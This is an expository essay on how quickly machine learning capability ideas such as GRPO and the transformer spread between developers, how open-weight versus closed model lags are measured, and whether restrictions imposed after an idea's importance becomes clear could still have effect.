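# How fast machine learning capability ideas spread once recognized, and whether restrictions imposed after that can still matter

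## What it means for a machine learning idea to be recognized and to spread

Machine learning advances partly through ideas, such as a new network design or a finding about how much data a model of a given size needs. Most of these ideas appear in papers that few people act on. A few turn out to make AI systems more capable, and developers often see this only some time after publication, when somebody gets a striking result. Researchers call the spread of such ideas between developers diffusion. Its speed matters for policy because a government or company that wants to restrict a powerful method usually has no reason to single it out until its importance is clear, and by then other developers may already have it.

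### Models, compute and weights

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text and code to produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular job. They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets and on feedback so that it answers questions. Pretraining is often the stage that needs the most computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, which gives a projection of more than $1 billion in pretraining compute for some models by 2027.

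Researchers measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, counts a model as "GPT-3-like" only if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP. Few organizations could afford that. The study estimates, with 85 percent confidence, that in the two years after GPT-3 only well-funded technology companies, some of them with academic or state partners, had publicly built such a model.

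Using a trained model is much easier than training one. Once training ends, the developer has a file of numbers, the model's trained parameters. It can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, or put the file online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Rethink Priorities estimated that by late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model on their own setup, because other organizations had released the weights of such models.

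Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and some of the stronger model's ability carries over. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with several smaller models distilled from it.

### Publication, recognition and use

A capability idea is a method, architecture or finding that lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less compute. Besides training larger models, developers have made significant gains with techniques that let a system spend more compute on intermediate steps before it answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found a better balance between model size and training data, and Rethink Priorities estimates that using it cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to roughly a third.

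A machine learning idea has at least three dates. It is published when outsiders can first read about it. It is recognized when competent developers outside the originating group treat it as important and act on it. The third date is when others use it, but use ranges from a weekend experiment to a flagship product, so that date means little until someone specifies the degree of use.

These dates can be far apart, as they were for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It saves resources by grading each answer against others to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented GRPO in February 2024 as one of two contributions. The other, which came first in the abstract, was a way of collecting mathematical web pages. GRPO raised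 the score of a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a test of competition mathematics. This was a solid gain, but it gave readers no reason to drop other work.

Eleven months later DeepSeek used the same algorithm, GRPO, on a far larger base model. In the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, rises from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the training run. Research interest shifted quickly. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the preprints that users of the AI platform Hugging Face vote up. In mid-2024 about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers among them dealt with RLHF, an older approach that trains on human preferences. By early 2025 about 65 percent dealt with GRPO. A shift that large is hard to explain as noise, but popular preprints are only 2 to 3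 percent of the total and a language model assigned the keywords, so the figures are better evidence of what was in fashion than of what companies used.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces the steps between the two DeepSeek papers. In 2024 the researchers applied GRPO after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, they applied it directly to the base model and used fixed rules to score each answer for accuracy and format. In January 2025 other developers were probably reacting to this whole combination, and GRPO was the part with a name and a formula that they could copy. Dating the recognition of GRPO to R1 therefore dates the recognition of the combination rather than of the algorithm alone.

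One rival, however, had moved much earlier. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek, used GRPO for its own mathematics models. The report came out in September 2024, seven months after the method and four months before R1. On a strict reading, recognition had already happened by then. It seems better to treat recognition as something developers reach one by one and to give a range, from at least one strong rival by September 2024 to a large part of the field in early 2025. Even the earlier date depends on what companies disclose, and another laboratory may already have been using GRPO without telling anyone.

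Recognition should be dated separately because failing to recognize an idea's value can be what holds back the strongest developers. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the computing power, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3. They seem to have lacked the conviction that such a model would be so useful and that its gains from scale would be so predictable.

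### The stages of spread

Once developers have recognized an idea, it tends to pass through the following stages.

1. People know the idea. They have read the paper, or heard enough about it to explain it to a colleague.
2. Someone outside the originating group writes working code.
3. Someone achieves a small-scale replication, an independent reproduction of the idea's characteristic effect on a much smaller model or task.
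4. Someone achieves a matched replication, an independent reproduction that reaches the original's performance under comparable conditions. Rethink Priorities uses a strict version: the newcomer trains a model with an identical architecture from scratch and lands within 2 percent of the original on the same tests.
5. Most developers adopt the idea as part of their ordinary practice.

The diffusion lag is the time from recognition to one of these stages (some researchers count from publication instead). A claim that an idea "spread in a week" is meaningless without a specified stage. For example, Hugging Face announced a "fully open reproduction" of R1 on January 28, 2025, according to its *TRL* documentation. An announcement that early marks the start of an attempt, but a reader could easily mistake it for a matched replication.

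Most ideas never get into shared code. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, followed seven open-source frameworks that many developers use to run reinforcement learning on language models. Between January 2025 and June 2026, researchers published 1,598 papers proposing a general method for such training, and the frameworks adopted 37 of the methods. Rejection explains very little of this gap. Maintainers publicly turned down or redirected proposals for only 12 of the other 1,561 methods, and about 95 percent never came up in the projects' public discussions. Releasing code did not set the adopted papers apart either. The share that had done so was 44 percent, the same as in a comparison sample. Frameworks are only one way for a method to come into use, since a company can add it to private software, but the pattern is consistent with a field in which attention is scarcer than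 information.

GRPO reached the last stage, at least in public software. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of a major release of one such framework, places GRPO in the framework's small stable core, and six of the nine libraries in the accompanying comparison offer GRPO or a similar method. Pan warns that a method's inclusion in a framework does not show that developers use it. As a partial check, he read the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models, looking for the 13 recent methods that three or more frameworks had included. Six reports stated that the developers had used at least one. Three described a variant under a name of their own, so a search by name will undercount an idea's spread. Names also vary across frameworks, four of which each use a different option name for "clip-higher", a small adjustment to the training formula.

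Developers usually go through these stages in order, but they don't have to. A rich laboratory may go straight from reading a paper to matching its result. Someone who downloads R1's weights has R1's abilities the same day, without writing any training code and perhaps without understanding GRPO. Just as commonly, a researcher understands the method perfectly but has no means of training a large model with it. The spread of an idea therefore needs to be measured separately from the spread of the capability.

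### Multiple discovery

Two groups sometimes reach the same idea independently, often because both build on the same earlier work. This is called multiple discovery, and it is an exception to the account above, which assumes that the idea travelled from one group to another.

GRPO closely resembles another method, RLOO. *Back to Basics*, posted by Arash Ahmadian and colleagues in the same month as *DeepSeekMath*, recommended RLOO for training on human preferences. Both methods score each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Hugging Face reports that large parts of the RLOO and GRPO code in its own software match almost line for line. The maintainers kept the code aligned on purpose, so the match somewhat overstates how similar the methods are, and *Back to Basics* contained nothing like the R1 result. Still, a developer who had never heard of GRPO could have arrived at something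 close to it in 2024. If that developer then published a reasoning model, an observer would very likely count this as another case of GRPO spreading.

The mistake matters because it inflates what a restriction could have achieved. Suppose one group keeps an idea secret and a second group is three months from finding it. Secrecy then keeps the idea from the second group for three months, however long it might have taken to spread from the first. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how long the rest of the world would have needed to find the idea on its own, which nobody can observe directly. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have found either a model with the same capabilities or the scaling laws behind it in about six months. The 90 percent interval runs from one month to eighteen, which shows how uncertain such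 estimates are.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general policy problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

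Both halves apply to machine learning ideas. In February 2024, a regulator would have had to pick GRPO out of many similar proposals based on a five-point gain by a small model. A screening rule broad enough to cover it would also have covered hundreds of methods that came to nothing. A year later, the method's importance was obvious, but the paper had been public all that time, a rival had used the method, and R1's weights were on private computers around the world.

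Collingridge was thinking of technologies that become hard to change as they become entrenched. Ideas are also hard to control because nobody can make readers forget a paper. But using an idea at full strength may still require scarce resources that somebody can withhold, so late control is conceivable. Late control here means a restriction on an idea's publication, transfer or use that begins only after its significance is evident. It has several possible targets, and each affects a different part of the idea's spread.

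- Publication. The original paper is out, so a restriction can reach only later papers and the practical details that the originators left out of the first one.
- Code and weights. Existing copies will stay where they are, though a rule could cover new releases. Weights matter especially because running a model costs less than creating it: for a GPT-3-like model, Rethink Priorities put the computing bill for the largest deployment it thought viable at about a fifth of the bill for development, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 68 percent.
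- People. Experienced engineers carry know-how that papers omit, and they take it along when they change employers. A control could limit whom they work for or advise.
- Use in large training runs. Here the restriction leaves the knowledge alone and applies to the chips and data centers that a developer needs in order to exploit it. In the GPT-3 cases, access to compute was the main obstacle for developers who wanted to build such a model, ahead of expertise.

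## How the speed of spread is measured

A government that notices an important new idea has time to act if developers need two years to put it to full use, but almost certainly not if they need two months. Published estimates range from days to several years, mainly because researchers time different things. An event clock counts the days between two dated events, such as the publication of a paper and the first outside reproduction of its result. An adoption curve shows how many papers use a method or model as it ages. A capability lag is the gap in test scores between two groups of models, expressed in months.

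### Event clocks

An event clock measures diffusion lag as the time between an idea's starting event and a later event that marks one stage of its spread. The result depends heavily on which events a researcher picks. For GRPO, seven months passed between DeepSeek's paper and the Qwen team's report, but only eight days passed between the release of R1 and Hugging Face's announcement of a reproduction.

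Measuring the spread of reasoning models raises the same problem. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. Whether R1 had caught up is debatable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined several reasoning benchmarks into one scale with a top score of 100. On this scale, R1 trailed the closed frontier by 12.1 points, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. The lag was therefore a little over four months to the first comparable open model and 8.5 months to one that matched the closed frontier.

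Event clocks come closest to timing the spread of the idea itself, because anyone can check the second group's paper or code to confirm that it uses the method. They also count small-scale replications, which never appear in rankings of the best models. But they miss companies that use a method in private and laboratories that tried it and failed. They also stop at the fastest follower, so they provide little information about how long later groups take. People mostly use event clocks to study ideas that became famous, which probably attracted more imitators than usual.

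The starting date is often the weakest part of the measurement, and not only for GRPO. The reasoning model R1 came four months after the release of o1-preview, but Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on spending more compute while a model answers. If rivals had recognized the broad idea by the beginning of July, the lag was more than six months. When recognition can be dated only to a range, the lag should be given as a range too.

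### Adoption curves

An adoption curve tracks many adopters instead of a single fast follower. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, built such curves for 62 language models. Let u(t) be the number of papers that use a model t years after its release. Time-to-peak is the t at which u(t) is largest.

Trišović started with 108,514 papers that cite the models. Many mention a model only as background, so Trišović used another language model to read the sentences around each citation and pick out cases where researchers had used the cited model to produce their results, which left 22,504 papers. Trišović then fitted a curve to the yearly counts of these papers for each model, found the peak, and regressed the logarithm of time-to-peak on release year. Time-to-peak was 27 percent shorter with each later release year, halving about every 2.2 years. When pooled by release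 year, models from 2019 peaked after 4.0 years and models from 2023 after 1.5.

The timing of a model's peak depends on how soon its use starts to fall as well as on how fast it rises. If two models gained users at the same speed, the one whose successor came out sooner would peak earlier, so earlier peaks alone do not show that new models spread faster. Trišović interprets the decline as displacement by newer models but notes that the data do not identify the mechanism. A second measure, the time for which use stays above half its peak, shrank by 23 percent per release year. Together, these results support faster replacement of models more strongly than faster adoption by researchers.

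The sample may also be biased. A model whose use is still rising has no peak yet, so the calculation excludes it, which removes the slow ones among recent models. Trišović tested for this by including only models with longer records. The effect weakened only modestly, so the bias probably doesn't explain most of it.

The study's bigger limitation for tracking capability ideas is that it covers scientists who use finished models and deliberately leaves out papers that contribute a technique, such as a variant of the transformer's attention mechanism. Researchers can draw the same kind of curve for a technique, as with GRPO's share of popular preprints or the transformer's share of papers. Such a curve shows when a method became normal among people who publish, but not how large their models were or how well the method worked for them.

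Older science provides a baseline. In a 2006 working paper, the economists James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan measured how ideas move through the American economy, using the lag between a scientific paper and the papers citing it. The lag between universities and firms was about three years. They relied mainly on the most common lag, which is the closest citation measure to time-to-peak. By this measure, the language models of 2019 and 2020, which peaked at 4.0 and 3.4 years, spread no faster than ordinary science had decades earlier. Models from 2022 and 2023 spread clearly faster.

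The average citation lag is longer than the most common one because some papers keep collecting citations for decades. Adams and Clemmons (2013), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, put the average at six years for papers from 1981 to 1999. Ideas spread faster where firms did more research and teams were larger, and more slowly when papers were complex. Machine learning has much corporate research and many large teams, so the same factors may explain some of its speed. These figures should not be compared with an event clock, because a citation appears only after somebody has done new work, written it up and published it, while a first replication can be a few lines of code and a chart.

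### Calculating a capability lag

A capability lag is based on what models can do rather than on papers. The followers are usually open-weight models and the leaders are closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) sets out the calculation in three steps.

1. Take a follower released on date D and note its score, S.
2. Go through the leaders in order of release until one has a score of at least S. Its release date is T.
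3. Subtract. The lag is D minus T.

For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the AI research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. DeepSeek's open-weight model V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scores 146.46. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, scores lower, at 142.03. The first closed model to reach V3.2's score was OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, 2025, which scores 147.27. D minus T is therefore 229 days, or seven and a half months.

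This calculation treats the scores as exact, but the index has a margin of error, and the gap of less than one point between V3.2 and o3 is well within it. Epoch AI therefore used a looser rule for the average it published in May 2026. Its researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted a follower as level with a leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the runs. They then looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the follower.

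This can move the starting date considerably. Suppose the test could not separate V3.2 from o3, or from any other model released before OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores 150.00 and came out on August 7, 2025. The lag would then be counted from August, and would be under four months on the day of V3.2's release. The strict rule measures the time since a leader first reached the follower's level, while the looser rule starts counting only when the leaders have clearly passed that level. Epoch AI's average lag for the first five months of 2026 is four months under the looser rule and six months if the follower must have the higher score.

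Researchers also have to decide when to measure the lag. Epoch AI measured it for every day in the period it studied, while yaroslavvb's chart shows it only when a new model appears. A daily average comes out longer because the lag grows by a day for each day between open-weight releases.

The choice of test can matter even more, as estimates for DeepSeek-V3, released on December 26, 2024, show. yaroslavvb uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months and the widest in the series. Cloutier and colleagues scored V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older, at 95.5, and called that a match. On the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, the first closed models to reach V3's level came out on September 12, 2024, a lag of three and a half months. Part of the disagreement arises because the Artificial Analysis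 index relies on today's hard benchmarks, so older models bunch together near the bottom and their order is unreliable.

### The published figures

Besides these general indexes, several groups have measured cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, uses a cyber version of the index that Epoch AI first assembled from about fifteen benchmarks.

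Other estimates measure different things. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on outside data about general performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which catalogues the group's work, includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a lag in days for individual models.

| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
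|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), reported as "around 3" |
| AISI | December 2025 | General performance, outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, best open-weight model | 3.4 months |
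| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, AISI's own tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first leading models of the agent era | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills, pooled benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon's Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

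Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones rose from three months in October to four in May, but this is not good evidence that the gap widened. The October figure averages almost three years, during which the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was briefly statistically level with the best closed model. The May figure covers five months, uses a different averaging method, and falls inside the October interval.

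AISI's range of four to seven months reflects the difference between two kinds of task more than uncertainty about one number. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models that were four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but followers plausibly copy single skills sooner than the ability to combine many steps. In internal tests through most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so the followers got closer on cyber skills.

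Cloutier and colleagues report the steepest trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose about four benchmarks typical of each, and time how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened the era. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 20 months after the November 2022 date that Epoch AI gives for GPT-3.5. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The catch-up time roughly halved from each era to the next.

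That trend rests on three data points, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the eras, tests and opening models in hindsight. They acknowledge that GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so if it were the opening model, the last step would be a reduction of less than a third. The direction is still believable, because Epoch AI's 14-month figure for GPT-4 also comes from the early period. The trend is also compatible with Epoch AI's flat average. An era opens when a leader jumps ahead, so Cloutier and colleagues measure how long unusually wide gaps take to close, whereas Epoch AI averages wide and narrow gaps.

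### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

A follower can fall further behind in ability while its lag in months gets shorter, because the lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In the first five months of 2026, the average gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model was 8 points. Leaders cover that distance in about seven months at the faster pace, but would need 16 months at the slower one.

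For example, yaroslavvb's chart shows GLM-5.2 lagging GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. Both score about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

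A measured lag also covers only the gaps that followers have already closed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. No open-weight model had matched them by July, so they did not affect the four-to-seven-month figure, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how long the next catch-up would take. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later compared those two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released its own in October and the weights in November. That is a lag of about five months to open weights, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". In this case the older lag was a good guide, even after a large jump.

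### Training for the test

Developers can train models on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises scores more than it raises the underlying ability. If followers do this more than leaders, public benchmarks understate the lag between them. Epoch AI sees signs of this, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. In 2026 these models lagged by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

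Users' experience also supports this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is another example. When it was announced in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities. But two months later, Barry pooled many cyber benchmarks and found the model six to seven months behind.

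Some errors instead make the lag look longer than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These effects are probably too small to account for a difference of several months. For general ability in 2026, a lag of six months or more seems a safer estimate than three or four months.

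### Models that developers hold back

The calculation uses release dates, but a developer may have a model long before anyone outside can use it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Anthropic's Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. In the worked example above, o3's publication date in Epoch AI's data is December 20, 2024, four months before its release. Counting from that date would make DeepSeek-V3.2's lag 346 days instead of 229, assuming o3 was as capable then as at its release.

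Followers also hold models back. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Delays by leaders and followers partly cancel out, and nobody can properly correct for these delays because developers rarely disclose when training ended.

Which date to use depends on the question. How far ahead the leading laboratory is should be counted from the end of training, since release dates understate its lead. The spread of an idea after recognition is better measured from the day outsiders first saw the result, because until then they had nothing to react to.

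### What a capability lag is made of

A capability lag includes the time a developer spends getting chips and training a model as well as the time it spends learning the method, so even a perfectly measured lag would not give the speed at which an idea spreads. Two developers might each match a leader after six months. One worked out the method in five months and trained its model in the sixth, while the other understood the method on the first day but waited five months for chips. Secrecy could have delayed only the first developer, and a limit on chips could have delayed only the second.

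Real cases mix these causes with others. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, has a nearly identical score and is less than five months older. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is more than a hundred times higher, although it labels that figure speculative. A follower may need so much less compute because it has better methods, because it relies on distillation, or because the leader used its compute wastefully. The lag alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

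Open-weight models are also only one group of followers. A closed rival may catch up sooner, and it then counts among the leaders in these comparisons. In Epoch AI's record of top scores, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, three and a half months after o1's full release. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the leaders' earlier performance within a year, according to a 2025 study in Epoch AI's catalogue. A government trying to keep reasoning models from all of OpenAI's rivals would have had a few months at most, while one concerned only with what people can run at home would have had longer.

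## The transformer after 2017

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published on June 12, 2017. Nearly all large language models now use it. Outsiders had code for it within a week and matched its published performance within ten months, yet in 2022 fewer than half of new research papers on language processing used it.

### How it works

A language system splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Before 2017, translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. Their network updates each token by taking a weighted average over all the tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. This operation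 is called attention, and it has a short formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, which the network calculates using learned parameters. A token's row in Q, its query, encodes the sort of information relevant to it. Its row in K, its key, encodes the sort of information it can supply, and its row in V, its value, holds that information. QKᵀ (the ᵀ means K's rows become columns) multiplies every query by every key, which gives a relevance score for each pair of tokens. The number of entries in a key is dₖ, 64 in the original model. Longer keys tend to produce more extreme scores, which slow learning, and dividing by √dₖ corrects for this. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the values.

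In the half of the network that generates the translation, a mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so the model cannot use the words it is learning to predict.

During training, a graphics processor (GPU) can calculate all these scores in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next. This made the transformer fast to train. The larger of the two published models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. This was more than 2 points above the previous best. The smaller "base" model scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on the same machine.

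### From the paper to working code

Some developers started building the transformer before Google released the code promised in the paper. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, one developer opened a project to build it in PyTorch, a machine learning toolkit, about 40 hours after the paper appeared, and another opened one for the Chainer toolkit within the next hour. Google created its own repository, tensor2tensor, on June 15 and announced it on June 19.

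The earliest project dates show only that people had started, since opening an empty project takes a minute. Firmer evidence comes from June 19, when the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (2017) reported that a third developer had already shared code written in Google's TensorFlow toolkit. Outside code therefore existed within a week of the paper's release.

The developer of that code wanted a quick test of the core idea on a small German–English dataset, and later admitted to several bugs, which other users had mostly pointed out. Ecosyste.ms' *A TensorFlow Implementation of the Transformer* lists masking and the encoding of word order among the parts that needed fixing. The Chainer developer made no serious attempt to confirm the paper's results, and the PyTorch project still listed its test scores as "coming soon" years later. None of the three projects is good evidence of a replication in the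 first week.

A matched replication was on record by April 3, 2018, when *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018) presented the original paper as a commented program of about 400 lines. Rush noted the transformer's reputation for being "quite difficult to implement correctly" and reported that OpenNMT-py, an open-source translation toolkit from his own circle, had reached 26.9 BLEU on the English–German test. That score is 1.5 percent below the base model's, within the 2 percent margin that Rethink Priorities later used for GPT-3. It is about 5 percent below the larger model's, but the base model is the fairer comparison because Rush's program follows that version.

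The toolkit took at most 295 days, the time between the two publications, to reach its score, and it may have done so well before Rush mentioned it. In December 2017, outside researchers were already presenting transformer-based systems at a translation workshop in Tokyo. Strong translation groups probably needed six months or less.

### GPT, BERT and Hugging Face

At first, the transformer was used mainly for translation. In a January 2018 paper, researchers at Google used only its decoder, the half that generates text, to write Wikipedia articles. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traces the use of transformers as language models to that paper. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT, which it released in June 2018. It pretrained the network on several thousand books and then fine-tuned it for tasks such as answering questions. In October, Google published a paper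 on BERT, which learns by filling in missing words from the context on both sides. Google released the code and weights about three weeks later, and within weeks Hugging Face had a PyTorch version that could load them. That version grew into the company's Transformers library.

| Date | Event | Time since the transformer paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2017 | Outside developers open the first two projects | 2 days |
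| June 19, 2017 | Google announces tensor2tensor; outside TensorFlow code is already public | 7 days |
| December 14, 2017 | Outside groups present translation systems in Tokyo | 185 days |
| April 3, 2018 | *The Annotated Transformer* reports a matched score | 295 days |
| June 11, 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT | 364 days |
| October 11, 2018 | Google publishes the BERT paper | 486 days |
| October 31, 2018 | Google releases BERT's code and weights | 506 days |
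| November 2018 | Hugging Face releases its PyTorch version of BERT | About 17 months |

### What released code and weights added

Google's code supplied details that readers struggled to get from the paper. In notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the Chainer developer complained that the paper was unclear about batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the parameters' starting values. The developer also suspected that the published learning rate, which sets the size of each update, worked only with very large batches. The project eventually copied several settings from tensor2tensor, including the encoding of word order, where Google's code seemed to differ from the paper.

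Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, lists what the library gave users "for free": correct padding of sentences, tuned optimizer settings, sensible batching and complete configurations that had worked for Google. With these, a small transformer reached 24.9 BLEU after a day on one GPU. GNMT, Google's earlier recurrent system, had needed 96 GPUs for a day to reach 24.6. Anyone with one GPU could now get close to what had recently been the best published result. Part of that gain came from the architecture, but the code spared users the weeks of trial and error that early outside projects were going through.

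Released weights also save computation. Google reported that pretraining BERT took four days on 4 to 16 of its Cloud TPUs, specialized machines that few university groups could use freely. Fine-tuning the model for a new task took at most an hour on one of them, or a few hours on a GPU. Researchers who downloaded the weights could skip pretraining, and Hugging Face's version let PyTorch users do so without changing toolkits.

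In *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026) extracted the names of methods, datasets and tools from papers at three leading conferences between 2000 and 2022. They scored each name by how often it appeared in the same papers as other names, measured in standard deviations above the average, and counted any score over 2.5 as high-impact. BERT scored 14.4 in 2019, the first year it appeared, and peaked at 43.3 in 2021, the highest score of any name. "HuggingFace" and "bert-base-uncased", the name of one particular set of BERT weights, also passed the threshold.

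Open weights cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also released GPT's code and weights, and the name "GPT" never scored above 4.7. BERT did better on the benchmarks used at the time, which gave researchers a reason to choose it, and its open weights made it easy to adopt.

### When recognition occurred

Machine translation researchers recognized the transformer's importance in 2017. Projects from the first week show enthusiasm among individuals, and by December established research groups were building systems on it. An April 2018 draft of Rush's commentary (Harvard NLP, 2018) called the transformer "instantly impactful" for machine translation.

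Recognition of the transformer's importance could also be dated to 2018. Until GPT and BERT appeared that year, few people had reason to think that one architecture, pretrained on ordinary text, would become the standard starting point for nearly every language task. On this view, the 2017 results showed that the transformer improved translation, but its value as a general method became clear only with the pretraining results.

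The measured speed depends heavily on whether recognition is dated from the transformer paper or from BERT. Hugging Face's version of BERT came 17 months after the transformer paper but about one month after the BERT paper. In July 2019, researchers at Facebook published RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained from scratch with better settings, which surpassed the original. That was 25 months after the transformer paper and nine months after BERT. OpenAI had already used the idea in GPT four months before BERT, so the later date is too late for at least one strong developer. OpenAI must have started work on GPT by the spring of 2018 at the latest.

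The two dates are best treated as dates for two different ideas. Translation researchers began to recognize the importance of the architecture in the second half of 2017, and GPT, the first prominent use by a rival laboratory outside translation, followed roughly six to twelve months later. OpenAI recognized the importance of combining a transformer with large-scale pretraining in early 2018, and much of the field had done so by early 2019. A government would probably have noticed only the combination, because the architecture alone had brought a two-point gain in translation quality, which was enough for translation companies to switch systems but hardly a reason to regulate. By the time BERT appeared, the architecture had been public for 16 months and at least four toolkits had working versions.

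### The slower adoption curve

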